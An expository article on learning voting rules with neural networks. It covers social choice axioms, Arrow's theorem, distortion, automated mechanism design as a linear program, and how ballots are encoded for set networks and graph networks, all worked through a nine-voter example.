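# Learning voting rules with neural networks: what automated mechanism design can and cannot guarantee

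## Voting rules, lotteries and social welfare

A voting rule is a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one collective choice. Electorates, hiring committees and recommender systems all use such rules. Their mathematical study, social choice theory, began in eighteenth-century France with an argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet about who should win an election when the voters disagree. Since then, people have mostly designed voting rules by hand, with one person proposing a way to count ballots and others working out its properties. A voting rule is a function from ballots to a winner, and neural networks can approximate a very wide class of functions, so researchers have begun to train networks to act as voting rules. Some train a network to copy a known rule, while others train it towards a goal, such as voter satisfaction or a list of fairness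 requirements, and then examine the resulting rule.

A learned rule is still a voting rule, so the theorems about voting rules apply to it. Stating those theorems requires some vocabulary.

### Profiles, rules and lotteries

An election has *n* voters and *m* candidates, which the literature often calls "alternatives" because the choice may be between policies or restaurants. Each voter submits a ballot, here a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst without ties. The ballot *abc* ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. A profile is the list of all the voters' ballots. A voting rule assigns a winner to every possible profile, or a set of winners if it allows ties. Three candidates allow six rankings, so a rule for nine voters must cover 6⁹ profiles, a little over ten million.

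If three voters submit *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, each candidate has one first, one second and one third place, so any rule that names a single winner has to favour some candidate or some voter. A lottery avoids this by giving each candidate a probability of one third. A function from profiles to lotteries over the candidates is called a probabilistic social choice function (PSCF) in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and a randomised voting rule in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026). A simple example is to draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate at the top of it. An ordinary single-winner rule is the special case in which every lottery gives one candidate probability 1.

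### Five rules and nine voters

One small election will serve as the example throughout. Nine voters rank three candidates:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | *abc* |
| 1 | *acb* |
| 3 | *bca* |
| 1 | *cba* |

Candidate *a* has a majority of the first places, five of nine, so *a* beats both *b* and *c* head to head by 5 votes to 4. This makes *a* the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Candidate *b* beats *c* by 7 to 2.

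Work on learned voting often uses five classical rules, and Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, trained networks to copy all five. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. With *m* candidates, Borda gives a candidate *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for each last place, and elects the candidate with the most points. Copeland elects the candidate who beats the most rivals head to head. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Kemeny scores each possible ranking of the candidates by counting its pairwise agreements with the voters' ballots, and elects the candidate at the top of the highest-scoring ranking. This is easy with three candidates, which have only six possible rankings, but the number of rankings grows rapidly with the number of candidates. Computing the Kemeny winner is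 NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on large elections.

| Rule | What it counts | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places | 5 | 3 | 1 | *a* |
| Borda | points | 10 | 11 | 6 | *b* |
| Copeland | rivals beaten | 2 | 1 | 0 | *a* |
| Maximin | votes in worst comparison | 5 | 4 | 2 | *a* |
| Kemeny | agreements of best ranking with this candidate on top | 17 | 16 | 11 | *a* |

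Borda is the only one of these rules that elects *b*. A candidate's Borda score equals the total number of votes the candidate collects across all head-to-head comparisons. Candidate *a* collects 5 + 5 = 10. Candidate *b* loses narrowly to *a* but beats *c* easily, and collects 4 + 7 = 11. Candidate *a* scores lower because four of the nine voters rank *a* last, while only one ranks *b* last.

Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place *s* and a last place 0, then *a* has 5 points and *b* has 3 + 5*s*, so *b* beats *a* when *s* exceeds 0.4. Plurality sets *s* to 0, and Borda sets it to 0.5 on this scale.

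### Axioms

Theorists mostly compare voting rules by writing down properties that a rule might have to satisfy, called axioms, and proving which rules satisfy them, because arguing about individual elections does not settle which rule is better. An axiom covers all profiles, so one profile where the property fails is enough to show that a rule violates it.

Two axioms concern equal treatment. *Anonymity* requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange ballots. Any rule that depends only on the tally "4, 1, 3, 1" in the example satisfies it, while a rule that always elects voter 1's favourite does not. Anonymity also reduces the ten million profiles of nine voters to 2,002 tallies. *Neutrality* is the counterpart for candidates. If every voter swaps *a* and *b* on the ballot, Borda must elect *a* instead of *b*, and it does. A rule that breaks ties alphabetically is not neutral.

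The *Pareto* axiom forbids electing a candidate if there is another candidate whom every voter prefers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, all 21 voters rank *B* above *D*, so *D* should not win. Few people object to this axiom. According to *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025), many standard rules, including Plurality, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny, satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Pareto on every profile.

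Agreement ends with the *Condorcet* axiom, which requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Borda violates it in the nine-voter election, and no other choice of points would make a scoring rule satisfy it in every election. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters in which *A* beats both rivals head to head. *A* has 31 first places and 39 second places, *B* has 39 first and 31 second, and they have equally many last places. *A* can therefore outscore *B* only if a second place earns more points than a first.

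Defenders of the axiom say that a Condorcet winner is stable, since no challenger could defeat that candidate in a majority vote. The mathematician Donald Saari has a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the same 81 ballots. Some of the ballots form balanced cycles like *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, which favour nobody, so it seems natural to let them cancel out. That leaves 48 voters, of whom 28 rank *B* first and *A* second, and 20 rank *A* first and *B* second. On that view *B* is plainly the better choice, and *A* won head-to-head only because of ballots that should not have mattered. The dispute is still open, so choosing a network that reliably elects the Condorcet winner, or one that behaves like Borda, means taking a side.

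The remaining axioms concern what happens when the ballots change. *Monotonicity* requires that a winner never lose by moving up on somebody's ballot. Plurality with runoff, a widely used rule, violates it. Under this rule, the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round. Suppose 6 voters submit *abc*, 5 *cab*, 4 *bca* and 2 *bac*. Candidate *c* drops out, and *a* beats *b* by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move *a* up to first place, *b* drops out instead, and *a* loses the runoff to *c* by 9 to 8.

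*Participation* requires that no voter get a better result by staying at home. Runoffs violate this too. With 4 ballots *abc*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cab* and 3 *cba*, the runoff is between *a* and *c*, and *c* wins. If two of the *abc* voters stay at home, *a* is eliminated instead and *b* beats *c* by 5 to 4, which those two voters prefer. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, no rule can satisfy participation and also always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. This result applies to learned rules as well.

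*Independence* (in full, independence of irrelevant alternatives) requires that the choice between two candidates depend only on how each voter orders those two. If two of the three *bca* voters in the nine-voter election change their ballots to *bac*, every voter still orders *a* and *b* as before. But *a* now has 12 Borda points to 11 for *b*, so the winner changes from *b* to *a*. Hornischer and Terzopoulou use a version for rules with sets of winners, which requires that if *x* wins and *y* loses on one profile, *y* must not win on any other profile in which every voter orders *x* and *y* the same way. All the rules they survey violate it in some cases.

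*Strategyproofness* requires that no voter gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. Borda violates it, since one of the four *abc* voters can gain by submitting *acb*. That takes a point from *b*, who then ties with *a* at 10, and this voter prefers even a coin toss between *a* and *b* to a certain win for *b*. Theorems on misreporting show that strategyproofness is the most demanding of these axioms.

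### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any procedure could satisfy a handful of such requirements at once. He considered procedures that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the whole group, rather than only a winner. The modern statement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives it, takes a fixed, finite set of voters and has five conditions:

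1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure has an output for every profile of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the output is always a ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking has *x* strictly above *y*.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group ranking matches on every profile and for every pair of candidates.
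5. Independence: if each voter orders *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, the group ranking orders *x* and *y* the same way in both.

Arrow proved that with more than two candidates no procedure satisfies all five.

Deciding each pair of candidates by majority vote satisfies independence by construction, but on the ballots *abc*, *bca*, *cab* it produces a cycle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Ranking the candidates by Borda points never produces a cycle, but it fails independence, as the nine-voter example showed. Copying one person's ballot satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

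Arrow's theorem applies to any method that computes a score for each candidate from the voters' rankings and sorts the candidates by score. Sorting by score always yields a ranking, so if the method accepts every profile, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, it must violate independence on some profiles, however much training data or computing power is used. The theorem doesn't establish how often the violations occur, so one rule can still be much better than another. The requirement to accept every profile is also too strong if the designer knows that some profiles cannot arise, as in Arrow's example of a society in which people care only about their own consumption. And the theorem covers only procedures whose input is rankings. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of people's preferences because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's.

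### The utilitarian approach

Economists in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham add utilities. They suppose that each voter has a utility function, which assigns every candidate a number for how much the voter would value that candidate's victory. A social welfare function then combines the voters' numbers into one score per candidate. (Arrow used the same term for procedures that turn voters' rankings into a single ranking, but from here on it means only a formula that scores candidates by utilities.) The utilitarian version takes the sum of the utilities, the Nash version takes their product, and the Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, takes the lowest. The welfare of a lottery is its expected welfare, which is the sum of each candidate's welfare multiplied by that candidate's probability of winning.

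On the axiomatic approach, a voting rule is good if it has certain properties, regardless of what the outcomes are worth to anyone. On the utilitarian approach, a rule is good if its winners have high welfare, and properties such as the Condorcet axiom matter only to the extent that they help achieve this. Because the utilitarian standard gives each rule a number, one can compare any two rules and try to improve the worse one. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, acknowledge that this approach assumes that voters have numerical utilities, that comparing them between people makes sense, and that their sum is the right thing to maximise. They accept that these assumptions do not hold in every setting. They have group recommendations and similar applications in mind, where users seem unlikely to dispute the assumptions. The case is weaker for electing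 a parliament, and Arrow's objection to comparing utilities between people has never had a fully satisfying answer.

Social welfare depends on voters' utilities, but Boutilier and colleagues use voters' rankings as a stand-in, for several reasons. People find it hard to put numbers on how much they value things but fairly easy to say which of two things they prefer. Much of the available data, such as past choices, also reveals only an order.

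### What rankings leave out

A ranking shows the order of a voter's utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. The table below gives three sets of utilities for the nine voters, each consistent with the ballots. Every voter's utilities add up to 1, and each cell lists the utilities for *a*, *b* and *c* in that order.

| Ballot | Voters | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 4 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 |
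| *acb* | 1 | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
| *bca* | 3 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 |
| *cba* | 1 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 0, 0.10, 0.90 |
| Sum | 9 | **5.00**, 2.35, 1.65 | 2.30, **4.30**, 2.40 | 2.05, 2.97, **3.98** |

In case 1 the supporters of *a* care a great deal and the rest are nearly indifferent, so *a* has the highest utilitarian welfare. In case 2 the supporters of *b* care most, and *b* is the best candidate. In case 3 the best candidate is *c*, even though *c* comes last under all five classical rules. The four *abc* voters barely distinguish between the candidates, and each of the other five values a win for *c* at 0.45 or more. The ballots are identical in all three cases, so any function of the ballots must return the same answer each time, and a single winner is wrong in at least two of them. Even a network with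 unlimited capacity and perfect training has this limit, because its input doesn't include how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

The choice of welfare function also matters. In case 2, the sum and the product both favour *b*, but the Rawlsian minimum favours *c*. Every voter gets at least 0.15 from *c*, while the worst-off voter gets 0.10 from *b* and 0 from *a*.

The standard measure of how much welfare a rule can lose in this way is distortion. It is the welfare of the best candidate divided by the welfare of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all utilities consistent with the ballots. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule never loses welfare. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) show in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that the loss can be substantial even with two candidates. If half the voters prefer each candidate, the winner's supporters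 may value both almost equally while the loser's supporters value only their own candidate, and then the loser has three times the winner's welfare.

For a given profile, one can compute the distortion exactly. Ebadian and colleagues proved that, when each voter's utilities sum to 1, there is always a worst case in which every voter divides the utility equally among some number of top candidates and gives the rest zero. With nine voters and three candidates, there are few such cases to check. If *a* wins, in the worst case the five supporters of *a* are indifferent between all three candidates, the three *bca* voters give all their utility to *b*, and the *cba* voter splits it evenly between *c* and *b*. The welfare of *b* is then about 5.17 and that of *a* about 1.67, a ratio of 3.1. If *b* wins, the worst ratio is 6. By this cautious standard, the Condorcet winner *a* is a safer choice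 than Borda's winner *b*.

A lottery does better than electing either candidate outright. Electing *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4 lowers the worst ratio to about 1.9, because no single set of utilities makes both candidates poor choices. In general, the Plurality winner tops at least *n*/*m* ballots, and each of those voters must value the winner at 1/*m* or more, so the winner's welfare is at least *n*/*m*². No candidate's welfare can exceed *n*, so the distortion of Plurality is at most *m*². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that picks a single winner without a lottery can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Borda's distortion is unbounded. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) reports that with lotteries the best achievable distortion grows only as the square root of *m*.

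These bounds all depend on the assumption that each voter's utilities sum to 1, or on some similar restriction. Without one, a single voter might have utilities a million times larger than everyone else's, and the best candidate would be that voter's favourite. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) therefore concludes that little can be inferred about utilitarian welfare from rankings when utilities are unrestricted.

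Distortion assumes the worst utilities that the ballots permit. A designer willing to assume a probability distribution over utilities can instead aim for high expected welfare, and the best winner may change. Boutilier and colleagues proved that Borda gives the highest expected welfare when utilities are uniform over an interval. Under this assumption, *b* is the right winner for the nine voters, although it is the riskier choice when judged by distortion.

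## Automated mechanism design: choosing a rule by optimisation

Boutilier and colleagues used a mathematical proof to find the best rule for an assumed distribution of utilities. A designer can also have a computer search for it. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Mechanism Design* proposed this approach, which became known as automated mechanism design. A mechanism, such as an auction or a voting rule, is a procedure by which people with private preferences reach a joint outcome. The designer describes one setting and an objective, and the computer returns the rule that best meets the objective in that setting.

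Until then economists had designed mechanisms by hand. Sandholm (2003), in *Automated Mechanism Design*, counts only a few general-purpose mechanisms from forty years of this work. Many of them rely on payments to keep people honest, which few electorates would accept. A rule computed for one setting doesn't need to be general. It can also avoid some impossibility theorems, because its behaviour on preferences that cannot occur doesn't matter. In voting there is little room to do this. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three candidates can win, every non-dictatorial rule that names a single winner sometimes rewards a false ballot. To avoid the theorem, a designer has to exclude some rankings in advance or use lotteries, which have limits of their own.

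### The problem in full

The designer supplies the candidates, the number of voters, each voter's possible preferences and their probabilities, and the objective. Conitzer and Sandholm call each possible set of preferences a "type". In an election, a type could be the ranking *abc* with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Everyone knows the possible types and their probabilities, but only the voter knows his or her own type. In the simplest version, each ranking has one utility vector, so a list of reported types is just a profile.

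The unknowns make up the rule itself. For every profile *P* and candidate *c*, let *x*(*P*, *c*) be the probability that the rule elects *c* when the voters submit *P*. The computer then has to solve this problem:

```
maximise     sum over all P and c of  q(P) · W(P, c) · x(P, c)

subject to   sum over c of x(P, c) = 1  and  x(P, c) ≥ 0
             for every profile P

and          sum over c of u(r, c) · x(P, c)
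                 ≥  sum over c of u(r, c) · x(P′, c)
             for every profile P, every voter and every false ballot
```

Here *q*(*P*) is the probability of profile *P*, and *W*(*P*, *c*) is the welfare from electing candidate *c*, for instance the sum of the voters' utilities. The voter's true ranking is *r*, and *u*(*r*, *c*) is the utility of *c* to a voter with that ranking. *P*′ is the profile after this voter alone replaces *r* with the false ballot. The first set of constraints makes every output a lottery, and the second makes the rule truthful.

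Suppose there are three voters, two of whom submit *bca* and *cab*. The third has the ranking *abc* with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and considers submitting *bac*. Under Borda with an even lottery for ties, the honest ballot leads to a three-way tie worth 0.5 to this voter. The false ballot elects *b*, also worth 0.5, so Borda satisfies this constraint. But if the voter valued *b* at 0.8, the tie would be worth only 0.6 and the lie 0.8. The constraints therefore protect only against voters whose utilities the designer listed. (Borda fails elsewhere even with the original utilities. If the others submit *abc* and *bca*, then *a* and *b* tie on 4 points, and the third voter can secure a win for *a* by submitting *acb*.)

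These constraints make honesty the best choice whatever the others report, a standard economists call truthfulness in dominant strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm also consider a weaker standard, Bayes–Nash truthfulness, which requires honesty to be best only on average, for a voter who knows the probabilities of the others' types and expects them to be honest.

Sandholm illustrates the difference with a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each values it at 100 with probability 0.2 and at 2 otherwise. Joint ownership is worth half as much to each as sole ownership, and each values burning the painting at −10. The table lists the rules that the software found and the expected welfare of each, calculated from these numbers.

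| Requirement | Neither reports attachment | One does | Both do | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies, no lotteries | husband | husband | husband | 21.6 |
| Bayes–Nash, no lotteries | joint ownership | the attached party | burn it | 32.5 |
| Bayes–Nash, lotteries allowed | husband 0.57, wife 0.43 | the attached party | husband 0.55, burn it 0.45 | 35.1 |

An arbitrator who knew the couple's true preferences would score 37.3. The threat of burning the painting deters people who care little about it from pretending to care a lot, although burning it pleases nobody. Under the strictest requirement, the husband always gets the painting because the objective does not include equal treatment. An optimiser provides only the properties that the designer wrote down, and designers can easily forget some. *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms* (Jameson, Hackl and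 Kleinbauer, 2003) discusses several properties that a designer may want besides a high score, including symmetry, familiarity and robustness.

### The revelation principle

The search can be limited to truthful rules because, by the revelation principle, no manipulable rule, once everyone has manipulated it, elects better winners than the best truthful rule.

The proof starts from any rule and the ballot that each type of voter would strategically submit to it. The designer puts an extra layer in front of the rule. Voters tell the layer their true preferences, and it submits the ballots they would have chosen themselves, so the winners are the same as before. For example, if a voter with the ranking *abc* would have submitted *acb* to Borda, the layer submits *acb*. If a voter lies to the layer, it submits a ballot that serves that voter no better, so honesty is optimal and the combined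 rule is truthful.

The strength of this truthfulness depends on the strategies. Under Borda, the best false ballot usually depends on what the others submit, so the layer achieves only Bayes–Nash truthfulness. The argument also assumes that voters manipulate whenever it benefits them. If they would be honest anyway, the truthfulness constraints only reduce welfare, as in the divorce case, where it falls from 37.3 to 35.1.

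Limits on computation weaken the principle further. Sandholm describes settings where running the best truthful mechanism is NP-hard, as finding the Kemeny winner is. A manipulable mechanism can shift the hard calculation to one of the participants. If that participant cannot do it, the designer gets a better result than the truthful mechanism would have given.

### Why lotteries make the search easier

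The objective and constraints above use only weighted sums of the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves in time polynomial in its size. If the rule must name a single winner on every profile, each *x*(*P*, *c*) must be 0 or 1 and the problem becomes combinatorial. Even with three voters and three candidates, there are 3²¹⁶ such rules, or about 10¹⁰³.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any truthful single-winner rule reaches a given expected welfare. This holds for both standards of truthfulness, even with two participants and the sum of utilities as the objective. According to Sandholm, the problem stays hard with a single participant and equally likely types. These results concern settings without payments, such as voting. If the designer can charge participants and doesn't count the money as a loss, a classical payment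 scheme maximises welfare and is easy to compute. The case where payments must add up to zero and nobody may end up worse off by taking part is unsolved, according to Conitzer (2026) in *Open problem*.

The proof for dominant strategies encodes a known hard puzzle, in which some pairs of points are linked and the aim is to pick as many points as possible without picking a linked pair. Each of two participants has one possible type for each point. If both report the same point, the rule can choose a good outcome or a poor one. If they report two linked points, the rule has to favour one participant. The other would then rather report the favoured participant's point, provided that the rule chooses the good outcome when both report it. So at most one of two linked points can have the good outcome, and finding the best rule means solving the puzzle.

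A coin toss removes the conflict, because when each participant has an even chance of being favoured, neither gains by lying and every point can have the good outcome. More generally, a lottery between two truthful rules is also truthful, so a solver can move gradually from one rule towards a better one. Allowing lotteries never lowers the best achievable welfare, since single-winner rules remain available as special cases.

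### The size of the program

With three candidates, three voters can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. With one utility vector per ranking, the program has 216 × 3 = 648 unknowns. Each voter has five possible false ballots on each profile, which gives 216 × 3 × 5 = 3,240 truthfulness constraints. An ordinary computer can easily solve a program of this size.

Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, so ten voters can produce 120¹⁰ profiles, about 6 × 10²⁰. Each profile adds five unknowns and 1,190 truthfulness constraints to the linear program. Solving the program is fast relative to its size, but the size grows exponentially with the number of voters, so Conitzer and Sandholm recommend it only for small numbers of participants.

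Symmetry makes the program smaller, but not small enough. If all voters have the same probabilities of each type, the designer can average an optimal rule over all permutations of the voters. The average satisfies the same linear constraints and has the same expected welfare, so requiring anonymity does not reduce the maximum expected welfare. The rule then needs only one lottery per tally, but there are still about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ tallies. Allowing several utility vectors per ranking would make the program even larger.

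### From a table to a trained rule

The solution of the linear program is a table with one lottery for each profile. To avoid storing the table, a designer can use a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes a lottery from any profile. A scoring rule that awards 1, *s* and 0 points has one parameter, *s*, while a neural network may have thousands or millions. The designer draws profiles from the assumed distribution, measures the objective on them, and adjusts the parameters to raise its average.

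*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* traces this approach back to automated mechanism design. Its influential early successes were in auctions, where training penalises regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. *Machine Learning?* (Firebanks-Quevedo, 2020) applied a similar idea to elections. Its framework takes a planner's constraints and a distribution of preferences and produces a voting rule.

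The formula may be too simple to express the best rule, though a larger network reduces that problem. Sampling causes a problem that is harder to fix. It works well for the objective, because an average over a few thousand random profiles is usually close to the average over all of them, but the constraints must hold on every profile. With five candidates and ten voters, training on ten million profiles would cover about one in 6 × 10¹³ of them. Training does not guarantee truthfulness on the rest, and if it only penalises violations, some may remain even on the profiles it used. A low rate of violations is also less reassuring when voters have a reason to look for them.

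Sandholm answered the complaint that computed rules are long and unintuitive by arguing that participants need to know only that honesty is their best strategy. This argument holds for an exact solution of the linear program if the list of types is right, but not for a trained rule that is truthful only on most profiles.

The assumed distribution also matters more in training than in the linear program. With dominant strategies, wrong probabilities in the linear program reduce welfare but leave the rule truthful, because *q*(*P*) appears only in the objective. In training, wrong probabilities mean that the designer checked the constraints on the wrong profiles. Some economists hold that mechanisms should not depend on such probabilities, which is known as the Wilson doctrine. Sandholm thinks it would be silly to ignore what a designer knows, and gives the example of a large company buying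 from established suppliers. His argument works well for procurement but is less convincing for an election with new candidates.

### Copying, welfare and axioms

A designer can train a network for three different purposes: to copy a known rule, to maximise welfare or to satisfy axioms.

To copy a known rule, a network trains on profiles labelled with that rule's winner, and it succeeds if it elects the same winner. On the nine-voter profile, a network that copies Borda should elect *b*. This kind of learning predates the use of neural networks. Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein (2008), in *Automated design of scoring rules by learning from examples*, proved that scoring rules are efficiently learnable, meaning that a manageable number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule that agrees with the target on nearly all profiles from the same distribution. Copying is useful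 when the known rule is slow to compute, as Kemeny is, but it cannot improve on that rule. A perfect copy of Borda, for example, violates the Condorcet axiom wherever Borda does.

Welfare maximisation is closest to the original linear program. If the designer assumes honest ballots and drops the truthfulness constraints, each profile can be solved separately. The best rule then elects the candidate with the highest expected welfare given the ballots, and it needs no lotteries. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute such rules from any distribution that can be sampled. Depending on the assumed utilities, a network trained to maximise welfare may choose a different winner from all five classical rules and still be correct.

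When the goal is to satisfy axioms, a single profile often has no correct winner, because many axioms constrain how a rule's choices on different profiles relate to each other. In 2013, Lirong Xia proposed using machine learning to construct social choice mechanisms with chosen properties. *DeepVoting* (2024) explains that learning is appealing here because, for some combinations of axioms, nobody knows whether any rule satisfies them all.

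Hornischer and Terzopoulou credit Xia with the idea of teaching axioms through additional training examples. To teach neutrality, the designer takes a profile where *a* wins, swaps *a* and *b* on every ballot, and adds the new profile to the training set with *b* as its winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that data tailored to an axiom did not make networks follow it better, so they instead trained networks directly on a measure of how far the networks violate the axioms. The designer still has to decide how much each violation counts, because some axioms conflict, as Moulin proved for participation and the Condorcet axiom.

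## How an election is encoded, and how well networks copy known rules

Before training a network for any of these purposes, a designer has to turn the ballots into a list of numbers. The simplest network, the multilayer perceptron, takes a list of fixed length and passes it through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the totals. The last layer produces one score per candidate, and the candidate with the highest score wins. The encoding of the ballots determines what information the network receives and, together with the network's design, whether the learned rule is guaranteed to be anonymous or neutral.

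### Writing out every ballot

A direct encoding lists the ballots one after another. Numbering the candidates 1, 2 and 3 would work in principle, but it imposes a meaningless order on them. Anil and Bao found that a "one-hot" code often works better. It gives each candidate a list with a 1 in that candidate's position and zeros elsewhere, so *a* is 100, *b* is 010 and *c* is 001. The ballot *bca* becomes 010 001 100, and the nine-voter profile becomes a list of 81 digits. For elections of varying size, the designer sets a maximum size and fills unused positions with zeros.

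These lists grow quickly with the number of voters and candidates. Anil and Bao allowed up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, which takes 99 × 29 × 29 = 83,259 inputs. Their perceptron had about ten million parameters, nearly all of them in the first layer, and could not accept more than 99 voters.

A perceptron of this kind also has no built-in symmetry between voters. The nine ballots in the example can be ordered in 2,520 ways, and each order is a different input. An anonymous rule must elect the same winner for all of them, but the perceptron has separate weights for each voter, so it can only learn this from examples. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also tried a convolutional network, a design made for images, by treating the profile as a picture with one pixel for each voter and rank. This network has the same problem because its output depends on which voters are next to each other.

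Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, used a shorter code with one digit for each pair of candidates. The digit is 1 when the voter prefers the first candidate in the pair and 0 when the voter prefers the second. With the pairs in the order *a*–*b*, *a*–*c*, *b*–*c*, *abc* becomes 111, *acb* becomes 110, *bca* becomes 001 and *cba* becomes 000. The nine-voter profile then takes 27 digits, but the code still depends on the order in which the voters are listed.

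### Averaging over the voters

Set networks remove the order. The simplest is DeepSets, which has two parts. An encoder turns each ballot into a list of numbers, using the same weights for every ballot. The network then averages these lists, and a decoder computes the candidates' scores from the average. If *h* is the encoder, *g* the decoder and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ the ballots, the output is

```
g( ( h(b₁) + h(b₂) + … + h(bₙ) ) / n )
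```

This rule is anonymous. If voters exchange ballots, the network adds the same *n* lists in a different order, which does not change their average, so the decoder returns the same scores. This holds for every profile and any weights, so the network is anonymous even before training. It also holds if the network adds the lists without dividing by *n*.

The other two set networks that Anil and Bao tested let the ballots interact before combining them. A graph isomorphism network treats each ballot as a node connected to all the others, and repeatedly updates each node using its own numbers and the sum of its neighbours' numbers. A Set Transformer updates each ballot's numbers with a weighted average over all the ballots, whose weights depend on the ballots' contents. Both networks treat every ballot alike and finish with an operation that ignores order, so both are anonymous. Hornischer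 and Terzopoulou adapted a language-processing method to build a network that also treats ballots alike and ignores their order. Their network treats each ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence, and averages the numbers that represent the words.

Set networks accept any number of voters, because an average of 200 lists has the same length as an average of nine. The number of candidates is still limited, since each ballot's code has a fixed length. Anonymity is optional. The designer of a recommender system with long-standing users may want to treat some users differently, and Anil and Bao note that attaching an identity code to each ballot allows this.

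### Three embeddings from voting theory

*DeepVoting* replaces the learned encoder with summaries that voting theorists already use. Each is a table with one row and one column per candidate or rank, whatever the number of voters:

- The *rank frequency* embedding counts how many voters put each candidate in each position.
- The *weighted tournament* embedding counts how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate.
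- The *tournament* embedding records only who wins each of these comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie.

For the nine voters (4 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 3 *bca*, 1 *cba*), the embeddings are:

| Candidate | Rank frequency (1st, 2nd, 3rd) | Weighted tournament (over *a*, *b*, *c*) | Tournament (over *a*, *b*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5, 0, 4 | –, 5, 5 | –, 1, 1 |
| *b* | 3, 5, 1 | 4, –, 7 | 0, –, 1 |
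| *c* | 1, 4, 4 | 4, 2, – | 0, 0, – |

Adding up the voters' one-hot ballots gives the rank frequencies, and adding up their pairwise codes gives the weighted tournament. Both are therefore anonymous by the proof above. So is the tournament, because it can be computed from the weighted tournament.

For an election with 44 voters and 11 candidates, the size used in *DeepVoting*, one-hot ballots need 5,324 inputs, while each embedding needs 121. The perceptrons in *DeepVoting* had about 100,000 parameters, a hundredth as many as Anil and Bao's networks.

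### Neutrality

An anonymous network is not necessarily neutral. If candidates *a* and *b* swap names, their rows in the embedding swap too, but a perceptron has separate weights for each row and may favour the candidate in the first row.

No rule that always names a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral for every size of election. Suppose there are two candidates and two voters, who submit *ab* and *ba*, and the rule elects *a*. If the candidates swap names, the ballots become *ba* and *ab*, and neutrality requires the rule to elect *b*. These are the same two ballots with the voters exchanged, so anonymity requires it to elect *a* again. Electing *b* at the start leads to the same contradiction. The only lottery that avoids it is fifty-fifty, because neutrality requires the swap to exchange the two candidates' probabilities and anonymity requires it to leave them unchanged. A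 network with both symmetries must therefore give *a* and *b* equal scores on this profile, and any later tie-break that always picks *a* will violate anonymity or neutrality.

Designers have several ways to pursue neutrality. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025), which trains networks to elect committees, randomly renames the candidates in each training profile. One of its sources of profiles always ranks the candidates in the same order, so without renaming, a network could learn to elect the same names every time. Renaming makes neutral behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Averaging a network's lotteries over all possible renamings guarantees neutrality but takes 120 runs per election with five candidates and about 40 million with eleven. Anil and Bao point out that a set network can treat the candidates, instead of the voters, as the set, which makes it neutral but removes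 its guarantee of anonymity.

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) gets both symmetries by turning the election into a graph with one node for each voter and one for each candidate. The graph is bipartite, meaning that edges run only between voters and candidates. Each voter is connected to every candidate by an edge with the value 1 − *r*/*m*, where *r* is the candidate's rank on that voter's ballot and *m* is the number of candidates. The nine-voter profile becomes 12 nodes and 27 edges, with the values 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In each layer, every edge updates its numbers from the two nodes it connects, and every node updates its own from the messages along its edges. After four layers, the network computes each candidate's score from that candidate's node.

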